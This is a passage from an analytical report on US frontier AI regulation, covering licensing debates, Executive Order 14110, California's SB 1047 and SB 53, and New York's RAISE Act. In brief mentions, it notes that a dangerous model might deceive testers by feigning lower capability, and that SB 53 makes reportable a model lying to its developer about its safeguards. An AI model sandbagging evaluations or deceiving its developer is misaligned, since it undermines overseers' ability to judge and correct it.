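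Supporters of licensing replied that it would not apply to small companies. OpenAI's leaders wrote in May 2023 that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licenses or audits. Bryson (2023), in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, quoted the passage as evidence that OpenAI wanted less regulation, since the threshold would exempt most AI products from oversight. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for smaller developers and rules limiting the movement of staff between the regulator and the industry.

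An exemption from licensing helps a startup that wants to sell a modest product, but not one that wants to overtake OpenAI. Microsoft had nearly 350 employees working on governance, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*, and a new competitor would have struggled to match that. But anyone training a model that could compete with OpenAI's already needs a very large budget, so the license might have been a small part of the barrier to entry.

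Supporters of openly released models, which anyone can download and modify, had a more specific fear, that such models would be banned. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said "doomsday scenarios" were helping people who wanted to ban open-source development, according to a Fortune (2023) article on the split between Meta and IBM on one side and Google and Microsoft on the other. Microsoft's blueprint gave some grounds for this fear, because it would have allowed highly capable models to run only in licensed data centers, with monitoring after release. Developers can't control where people run a model once its weights are published, so the rule would in practice have banned open release of any model above the threshold.

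Casado argued that openness makes software safer, because thousands of people can inspect the code for flaws. This is a good argument for ordinary software but a weaker one for AI models, which consist mostly of numbers that nobody can read line by line. Casado incorrectly told the senators that recent advances had solved this "black box" problem.

Critics also asked what an applicant would have to prove. Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar at the University of Colorado, told Understanding AI that she was "a little perplexed" by Altman's proposal. According to the article, a model dangerous enough to justify the system might also be able to deceive testers by pretending to be less capable. Guha and colleagues estimated that creating an agency and testing standards would take months, if not years. *An FDA for AI?*, by the Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell, concluded that drug-style approval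 would suit frontier AI poorly if regulators applied it simplistically.

Anderljung and colleagues agreed that nobody yet had a robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities, so they put standards first in their plan. This order addresses the objection to licensing in general, but not the objection to requiring a license in 2023. The Center for AI Policy argued that waiting was dangerous because models were already becoming able to scale up targeted phishing and help non-experts cause pandemics.

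Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, doubted that a government could enforce licensing at all. Their article in AI as Normal Technology, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, uses Falcon, a leading open model of the time, as an example. Its developers trained it on 384 chips for 60 days, which would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the article's cloud prices of $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour. Kapoor and Narayanan put the cost below $1 million because large customers get discounts. They also noted that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They argued that once costs fall far enough, too many people can build a given model for officials to police them all, so licensing would delay its spread by a few years at most.

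A few years could still be valuable if developers and governments used them to prepare. If training costs fell at the rate seen for image classifiers, a $100 million training run would cost $1 million after about eight and a half years, though costs for language models have fallen faster. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the one about competition, because a license that nobody can enforce won't keep competitors out unless honest startups obey it while determined evaders ignore it.

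The legal objection was narrower. Kaminski thought courts would strike down a license requirement for generating political speech with AI, because it would be a prior restraint, or a ban on speech before it occurs. A later study of litigation risks, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), found that the First Amendment may protect some algorithms and outputs but does not rule out licensing. Its recommendations are mostly about careful drafting, such as defining when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model.

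Stigler's theory predicts that market leaders will seek barriers to entry and challengers will oppose them. It explains many of these positions but not Google's. In June 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft told the Commerce Department that a new national agency should license developers, while Google said existing agencies could do the job, according to the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?*. Google called its alternative a "hub-and-spoke model" in a filing that Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'* welcomed. Google could have afforded a license as easily as any company. Perhaps it expected to fare better with regulators it already knew than with a new one its competitors had helped design.

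### How company support faded

OpenAI began to qualify its position within weeks. Its June 2023 filing suggested that registration and licensing may be necessary for future models with significant risks, according to Search Engine Journal. Microsoft remained supportive for longer. In September its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) that the Blumenthal–Hawley framework included many of the company's own principles. He asked for more attention to AI's opportunities but did not object to the licensing requirement.

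In May 2025 Altman asked the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from what he had said two years earlier. Several changes since 2023 could explain the shift even if OpenAI's original request was sincere. A threshold set above the models that existed in 2023 would at first have applied only to products OpenAI had not yet built, but by 2025 it might have covered products on sale. Competition had also grown, and a new administration wanted fewer rules. The public statements don't show which of these mattered most to Altman.

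### The reporting duty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required developers to give the government information, but not to ask for permission. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct parts of the economy for national defense. The order relied on the government's power under the act to survey companies about the country's industrial capacity.

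The duty applied to any company developing, or planning to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also covered owners of large computing clusters, defined as machines in one data center with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that minimum capacity would take about 11.6 days to reach the main threshold at full capacity, and in practice several weeks. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, took about a fifth of the main threshold, so the order would not have covered it.

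Developers above the threshold had to report:

- their training plans and how they protected the training process from attack;
- who owned the model's weights and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it do something dangerous, and what the company had done about them.

Owners of large clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

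The reporting duty took effect in January 2024. According to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data*, the White House said companies were beginning to share vital information, including safety test results, before releasing their models. The Commerce Department declined to say which companies had to comply, so the public could not find out who had reported or what they had reported.

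The order set no waiting period and gave officials no power to stop a release, but industry groups still complained, according to Axios, that a government review process would slow innovation. The groups may have feared that reporting would lead to review, and they may also have been repeating a general argument against regulation. In his statement to a Senate forum, Ng had likewise grouped licensing with burdensome reporting, naming both as rules that large companies hoped to get by stirring up fear.

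SC Media collected comments from cybersecurity executives, most of whose companies would not have had to report. Craig Burland of Inversion6 thought that a test based on "serious risk" to security was subjective enough to miss "the next OpenAI altogether". John Allison of Checkmarx wanted to know what the government would do with the information. Wheeler approved of the order and said it had shown that the government could require red-teaming without licensing anyone.

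In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would notify the department of any training run or computing cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Officials expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. The public could comment until October 11, less than four weeks before the presidential election.

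Republican critics objected mainly to the legal basis, arguing that Congress had written the Defense Production Act to secure military supplies, not to supervise software. The party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the whole order. Donald Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule.

The repeal is weak evidence that frontier developers found reporting intolerable. Reporting was one part of a long order that also covered civil rights, immigration and the government's own use of AI, and Republicans objected to much of the rest. No frontier developer is known to have challenged the reporting duty in court. The repeal did show that the duty was fragile, because a president could end it without the vote in Congress needed to repeal a statute.

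### Voluntary commitments and the first government tests

Companies that disagreed about licensing agreed on voluntary testing. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would have their models tested internally and externally before release, protect model weights and share information about risks. Nine more companies, including IBM, joined later. Meta and IBM, the most prominent corporate defenders of open models, therefore accepted outside testing as long as they could choose the testers and decide what to do about the results.

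At the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023, several governments and leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. The British government set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to do this work. The agreement was not binding and did not specify when a company had to hand over a model or how much of it the institute could examine.

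The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that developers were pressing the UK AI Safety Institute to say how long its tests would take and how it would give feedback. In April, Politico reported that most leading developers had not given the institute access to their newest models before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Meta's Nick Clegg told Politico that companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before deployment a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

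These complaints were mostly about timing and duplication. A few weeks of testing can take up much of the time between finishing a model and selling it, and a company that gives one government access can expect others to ask. The dispute also fits the explanation that companies fear losing control, because they had publicly accepted the principle of testing but resisted when a government tried to test their most valuable unreleased products. However, reporters relied partly on unnamed sources, and neither side published the terms.

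Relations between AI companies and the government institutes improved later in 2024. Anthropic gave the UK AI Safety Institute an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results after both models were released. Neither institute could delay a release. The US government kept this voluntary approach in its executive order of June 2026.

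These tests were more intrusive than the January 2024 reporting duty, because outsiders ran the models themselves instead of relying on the company's account. Yet two leading developers agreed to the tests, while industry groups attacked the duty. A company could withdraw from a testing agreement, but not from the duty.

### Licensing without a bill

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft publicly asked for licensing, the most restrictive measure, while industry groups objected to reporting, one of the mildest. These positions are not directly comparable, because reporting was a legal duty with a deadline, while licensing was an idea with no settled threshold, standards or starting date. A company could therefore support licensing without accepting specific obligations. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), but he and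 Hawley introduced no licensing bill that year or the next. In the European Union, where a binding text existed, several governments and AI companies fought over its rules for foundation models late in 2023.

The closest thing to a federal licensing bill in this period was the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Mitt Romney and four other senators from both parties introduced on December 19, 2024. Four of the five had outlined it that spring in a framework for the "very largest and most advanced models", according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office.

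The bill would have set up an office in the Commerce Department and worked as follows:

1. The office designs a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and may not require tests for anything else.
2. A developer that wants to release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations runs the test itself and sends in the results.
3. The office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days.
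4. If it finds that the developer has not reduced the risks enough, it may prohibit the release.
5. The developer may ask for another review and may appeal to the commerce secretary, each with a 90-day limit.

Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison, and other violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. But the bill gave the office a veto rather than requiring a license, so a developer could go ahead if the office did nothing. The bill did not expressly forbid a release during a review, although the secretary could have set timelines by regulation.

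The bill expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later, so companies had little reason to fight it. Blumenthal and Hawley did not produce a bill requiring evaluation before release until September 2025. It would fine developers $1 million a day for deploying an advanced model without taking part in the evaluations, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Altman had changed his message to the Senate four months earlier.

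## 2024: California's SB 1047 and its veto

While Congress was still discussing licenses, California's legislature passed a detailed bill for frontier developers. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It would have regulated how companies build and test their models, whereas most state AI bills dealt with harmful outputs such as misinformation or discrimination. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), no other state effort on AI had generated as much controversy. Both houses passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

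### What the bill required

The bill changed substantially in seven months. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes an early version from March 20. That version covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or expected to perform as well as one. Before training, the developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out "hazardous capabilities", such as helping someone make a mass-casualty weapon. If it could, it certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most other duties. Otherwise, it had to secure the model, write a safety protocol and follow guidance from a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division.

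By June the bill applied only to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, and it required outside audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), no longer asked developers to rule out dangers in advance. Its main provisions were:

- It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning one of these models created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million.
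- Developers had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant mass casualties, $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous crimes, or something of similar gravity. They could not release a model while such a risk remained.
- Before training, they had to be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model they controlled. They also had to publish a safety protocol, with redactions.
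- From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year, with access to unredacted material.
- Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general.
- Cloud companies had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.
- Employees who reported violations or serious dangers to the state gained protection from retaliation.
- A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve yearly updates to the computing thresholds.

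The bill did not create a licensing system, because developers needed no official approval to release a model. A developer would judge the risk itself and might then have to defend that judgment in court. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing power would risk up to $20 million for a first violation and up to $60 million for a later one. These penalties required harm, a theft or an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction over any violation before anyone was hurt.

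The bill's incident-reporting duty was broader than the one California adopted a year later in SB 53. Developers would have had to report any theft of model weights, failure of controls or unrequested autonomous behavior that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had followed.

### What the letters attacked and what they left alone

The most detailed letters came from Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic (2024) wrote to the legislature on July 23 that it would support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. It mainly objected to enforcement before harm occurred. Anthropic thought AI safety was too young a field for the state to decide which precautions worked, and it reported finding many ambiguities in its own safety framework when it first applied the framework to a product. It wanted companies to write and publish their own protocols, and the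 state to punish false statements about them. Under this proposal, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe that resulted from its poor protocol.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) criticized the bill clause by clause in a 14-page letter to Wiener on August 2, objecting to the thresholds, the perjury provision, the penalties, the audits, the shutdown capability and the treatment of open models. It also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce. OpenAI (2024) wrote on August 21, after the main amendments, and argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because weapons risks are a matter of national security. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He was nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the safety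 protocols and the new board, but its complaint was that a state would oversee them.

| Provision | Anthropic, July 23 | Andreessen Horowitz, August 2 | OpenAI, August 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement before harm | Narrow it sharply | Penalties and shutdown orders too severe | Should be federal |
| New state agency | Abolish it | Too much discretion | Should be federal |
| Perjury | Remove it | Reconsider it | Already removed |
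| Shutdown capability | Not mentioned | Hackers could exploit it | Not mentioned |
| Yearly audit | Not mentioned | No agreed standards; hard on startups | Not mentioned |
| Incident reports | Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Checks on cloud customers | Remove them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Whistleblower protection | Narrow it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

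Incident reporting attracted little opposition. Anthropic objected to the 72-hour deadline because it thought reporting that soon would distract people still dealing with the incident. Andreessen Horowitz attacked almost everything else in the bill but did not mention the duty to report. It may not have minded the duty, or it may have chosen to focus on clauses that would alarm more people.

Audits met more resistance. Andreessen Horowitz argued that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety, and that competitors could obtain confidential findings through a public records request. The final bill addressed the second complaint by exempting audit reports from the state's records law. The lack of standard measures was harder to fix, and critics without a stake in the matter had raised the same problem about AI audits in general.

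Less is public about the letters from Google and Meta. Google said the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta wrote in June that nobody had yet established benchmarks for the bill's safety tests, so the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", as the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported. Meta also objected that developers would be liable for scenarios they weren't equipped to prevent, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). The Markup found that the large companies had said little about whistleblowers, even in lengthy letters. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, thought their real worry was liability, because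 software companies weren't used to it.

Market leaders did not behave as Stigler's theory of regulation predicts. No big technology company had publicly supported the bill by early summer, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, even though opponents called the bill a way for big companies to shut out competitors. A legislative analysis listed IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless amended and Meta as having "concerns". Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic either lobbied against the bill or belonged to trade groups that did.

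Academics were divided. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, called it "well-meaning" but said its penalties and restrictions on open-source development would harm innovation nationwide, according to CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024). Members of Congress from Wiener's own party also opposed the bill. In an August 7 letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren warned that companies might leave the state or withhold models from it. A week later eight of California's House Democrats, including Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported.

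### What the August amendments bought

On August 15 an Assembly committee passed a much-amended bill. Compared with the text that the July and early August letters had criticized, the final version made these changes:

- Civil penalties replaced criminal penalties for perjury.
- The Frontier Model Division disappeared. The state's Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers.
- Penalties before harm became much narrower, though injunctions remained.
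- Developers had to take "reasonable care" where the earlier text had required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe enough.
- The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning came in, and a rule on uniform pricing went out.
- Contractors could use the developer's internal whistleblower process and did not need their own.

The amendments tightened auditing by making the state's previously optional rules for auditors binding and letting the attorney general seek penalties against auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings, according to the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The 72-hour deadline and the checks on cloud customers did not change. Wiener conceded that the amendments did not include everything people had requested, but said they addressed the industry's core concerns, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly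 Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

The amendments changed Anthropic's position. On August 21 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the new bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested. Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It thought a company of its kind could manage the burden, and it valued the requirement to be honest about safety protocols. It was still worried about injunctions and the deadline for reporting incidents. It was now also concerned about audits, because auditors would have to assess "reasonable care" under binding state rules and might lose sight of the main safety questions.

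Winning Anthropic's conditional support meant giving up enforcement before harm occurred, which Wiener had been reluctant to do, according to The Nation (2024). A researcher at a leading company told the magazine that safety colleagues there were annoyed with Anthropic's July letter, which suggests that a company's official position may not reflect what its staff think.

Other opponents hardly changed their positions. The California Chamber of Commerce told legislators on August 23 that no amount of fine-tuning or clarification could repair the bill (CalChamber, *Floor Alert*, 2024). In a letter of August 19, Lofgren and her colleagues acknowledged the changes but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). OpenAI also opposed the amended bill. If perjury and the new agency had been these opponents' main concerns, the amendments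 should have softened their opposition. The duty of care, the liability attached to it and the prospect of state-level regulation all remained, and one or more of these probably mattered most.

OpenAI's demand for federal rules was consistent with its 2023 request to Congress, but it placed little burden on the company while no federal licensing bill existed. Anthropic agreed that the federal government might be better placed to set rules on national security but doubted that Congress would act soon enough.

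### Jail, startups and open models

Wiener and his allies accused opponents of misrepresenting the bill. The worst example was a letter from the startup incubator Y Combinator, signed by more than 130 founders, saying that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener correctly called this categorically false. The perjury clause punished developers for lying to the state about a model, and an honest mistake about how someone might misuse it was not a crime.

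Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful version of the argument. It accepted that perjury had to be willful, but pointed out that executives would be swearing to guesses about the size of future harms, and so would list every conceivable risk, making their statements less useful to the state. The objection was reasonable, and the August amendments largely answered it.

Its claim that the bill would soon cover many startups was weaker. It counted Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4 as above the bill's fine-tuning threshold. But their developers had trained all three from scratch, and the threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. Falling prices for computing power would also have removed models from the bill's coverage, because it did not cover a training run of 10²⁶ operations that cost less than $100 million.

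Opponents kept using some of these descriptions after the bill's text had changed. In September, CalChamber (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that it demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability". The final bill required reasonable care, a standard from ordinary negligence law, and required courts to consider the quality of a developer's protocol and how it compared with those of similar companies. The complaint about culpability had a little more basis, since the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk did not mention what the developer knew.

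The opponents' best argument was about open models. A company that keeps its weights private can fix a problem later, but one that publishes them can't withdraw them or stop a stranger from removing the safeguards. The bill required testing to account for such changes, so before releasing a Llama model, Meta would have had to judge whether a modified version might help cause a catastrophe. In a joint letter with the open-model groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face, Mozilla (2024) accepted that safety was a shared responsibility but wanted the law to divide it in a tailored and proportionate way.

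Wiener replied that the bill did not ban open-source releases, and the final text made allowances for them. The duty to shut models down applied only to copies the developer controlled, and harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere didn't count. Open models were still at a disadvantage, because publishing weights removes a safeguard. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese developers took the lead in open models even though the bill was vetoed.

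Critics also complained that the bill's duties were vague. Fortune (2024) reported that opponents feared developers couldn't tell what compliance involved or when they would be held responsible for a customer's changes to a model. Andreessen Horowitz noted that the earlier text defined "reasonable assurance" only as something less than certainty. But Anthropic, Meta and the bill's other critics also said that the science was too immature for precise rules. If legislators had accepted both arguments, they could have required little more than disclosure.

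### Polls for and against

Rival polls described the bill too differently for their results to be compared. Transformer reported 77% support among Californians, citing a survey for the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill. Pollsters asked about requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks, and the question did not mention liability or shutdowns.

CalChamber's own poll in August found 28% in favor and 46% against. CalChamber told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency to determine how companies could develop AI, that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed the agency, and that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. The sponsors' question left out the costs, but CalChamber's was worse because it described companies that spend over $100 million training one model as small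 startups. After the veto, the co-sponsor Economic Security California Action claimed in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the public was firmly behind the bill. The polls support the narrower claim that Californians liked the idea of mandatory safety testing.

### The veto

The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 on August 28 and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article. In May the Senate had approved a stricter version by 32 to 1. Senate opposition grew even though the bill had become milder, which suggests that the summer's campaign had some effect.

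Newsom (2024) said in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that he vetoed the bill because it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

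Newsom's objections differed from those of most opponents. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the bill's thresholds would catch too many small companies, while Newsom objected that they would miss dangerous small models. He also rejected two common industry arguments. The trade group NetChoice had called the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical" in *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), but Newsom said the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. OpenAI had wanted to leave the subject to the federal government, but Newsom thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

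In his veto message, Newsom did not criticize the audits, the incident reports or the shutdown capability. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and in May he had warned an industry audience that overregulation could put the state in "a perilous position". Economic worries may have influenced him more than he acknowledged in the message. But he seems not to have objected to regulating large models in general, since a year later he signed SB 53, which also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

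## 2025: disclosure and incident-reporting laws in California and New York

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three experts for advice on regulating frontier models: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Fei-Fei Li, who had criticized the bill. Their report shaped SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which its governor had rewritten to resemble California's law. Both states require companies to publish what they do about catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. Early versions of both bills also required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

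### "Trust but verify"

The experts circulated a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and published the final version on June 17. The report did not endorse any bill. Its principle was "trust but verify", meaning companies should publish information about their models and outsiders should be able to check it. It recommended third-party evaluation with legal protection for the evaluators, whistleblower protection, and a system for reporting harm after release.

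Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, so the experts also tried to define what counts as evidence. They argued that forecasts and simulations also counted, as did the history of other industries, such as tobacco, where companies hid what they knew about smoking and cancer. Since developers know the most about their own models, mandatory disclosure would also give officials the evidence to judge whether stricter rules were necessary.

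Most of the recommendations resembled what Newsom had just vetoed, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out, but the experts said little about legal liability. This made the recommendations much easier for companies to accept, because liability was probably one of their main objections to SB 1047. In July, Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, amended his new bill, SB 53, to follow the report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

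### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires every developer above its compute threshold to publish a short description of each new model and report critical safety incidents. Only developers that also exceed the $500 million revenue threshold must publish a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments and report to the state on internal use.

A framework must cover ten subjects, including the point at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased weights, and the use of outside evaluators. The California Legislature set no minimum standard for any of them, so a company could presumably comply by writing that it seldom uses outside evaluators. A company can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

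Developers have 15 days to report an incident, the deadline Anthropic requested in 2024, when SB 1047 allowed 72 hours. Only one kind of reportable incident, a model deceiving its developer, need not involve harm. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the example of a developer that, during routine testing, catches a model lying about how well its safeguards work. Wiener's office called the duty to report such deception a world first.

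The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that reporting a concern contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other staff are protected only by California's general whistleblower law, which mostly covers reports of illegal conduct.

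Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just reaches the $500 million threshold. The penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

### What legislators removed

Legislators cut much of SB 53 shortly before the final vote. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists 13 changes made to address opponents' concerns, the first of which removed independent audits. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers. The committee had described an earlier amendment that required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in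 an emergency, but the signed law does not include this requirement.

The audits would not have begun until 2030, so removing them saved companies no money for more than four years. Opponents may have objected to audits in principle, or expected a later legislature to bring the date forward. The committee did not name the opponents who had asked for the change. Transformer reported that companies were lobbying more quietly than in 2024, mostly in Wiener's office rather than in op-eds. Culpepper would expect business to do well in this kind of setting.

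Without audits, enforcement depends heavily on insiders telling officials when a company is ignoring its framework. Yet legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The committee noted that this left outside red-teamers and auditors unprotected, although they are among the people most likely to notice a problem.

| Provision | SB 53, earlier version | SB 53, signed | RAISE, earlier version | RAISE, final |
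|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | From 2030 | None | Yearly | None |
| Ban on releasing unsafe models | None | None | Yes | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Incidents reportable before any harm | More kinds | Deception by a model | Stolen weights, failed controls and unrequested behavior, if they showed increased risk | Deception by a model |
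| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees in safety roles | Employees and contractors | None |

### New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wanted developers to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents. An early text from the New York State Senate included all four requirements. It required a yearly audit by an outsider with access to unredacted material, in language much like that of SB 1047.

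Legislators cut the audits and the whistleblower protections before passing the bill on June 12, 2025. Bores's office believed that state labor law already covered most or all of the conduct in the whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The bill still prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) labels this ban strict liability, though a ban on unreasonable risk is closer to negligence. The ban also resembled the duty that had caused so much trouble for SB 1047.

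Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill. New York governors can sign a bill on condition that legislators later amend it, and Hochul reportedly threatened to veto this one unless they replaced the whole text with California's law. She complained in a memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it on December 19 after reaching a compromise with Bores, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments removed the ban on unsafe releases, cut the maximum penalties by 90%, and take effect on January 1, 2027.

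Bores kept some provisions that are stricter than California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The state attorney general can sue over violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and, unlike California's agencies, will have general power to write further rules, including new publication requirements.

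Large developers must also file a statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They must renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which would come to only $365,000 a year. The requirement resembles licensing only a little, since the statement covers just the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and officials cannot refuse a filing because a model is dangerous. *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) describes it as a registration-style program. It is therefore close to registration, the weaker option in Altman's 2023 request for "licensing or registration requirements".

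### Anthropic and the trade groups

Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing in its letter to legislators that the bill would make existing practices mandatory for every large developer and avoid the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also worried that without a law, competition would tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. Such a law requires little new work from Anthropic, which already publishes a safety framework and detailed model reports, and it prevents competitors from gaining an advantage by publishing less. This fits the congressional staffer's account, in the study by Wei and colleagues, of companies that want their own practices written into law.

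The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) told legislators jointly that they would oppose SB 53 unless amended. That was milder than the Chamber's position in August 2024, when it said no clarification could repair SB 1047. They thanked Wiener for the recent changes but still had several complaints:

- The law should cover models according to their risk, because small companies can build dangerous models too.
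- Quarterly summaries about internal use were unnecessary, and hackers or foreign governments might steal them.
- A company might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days.
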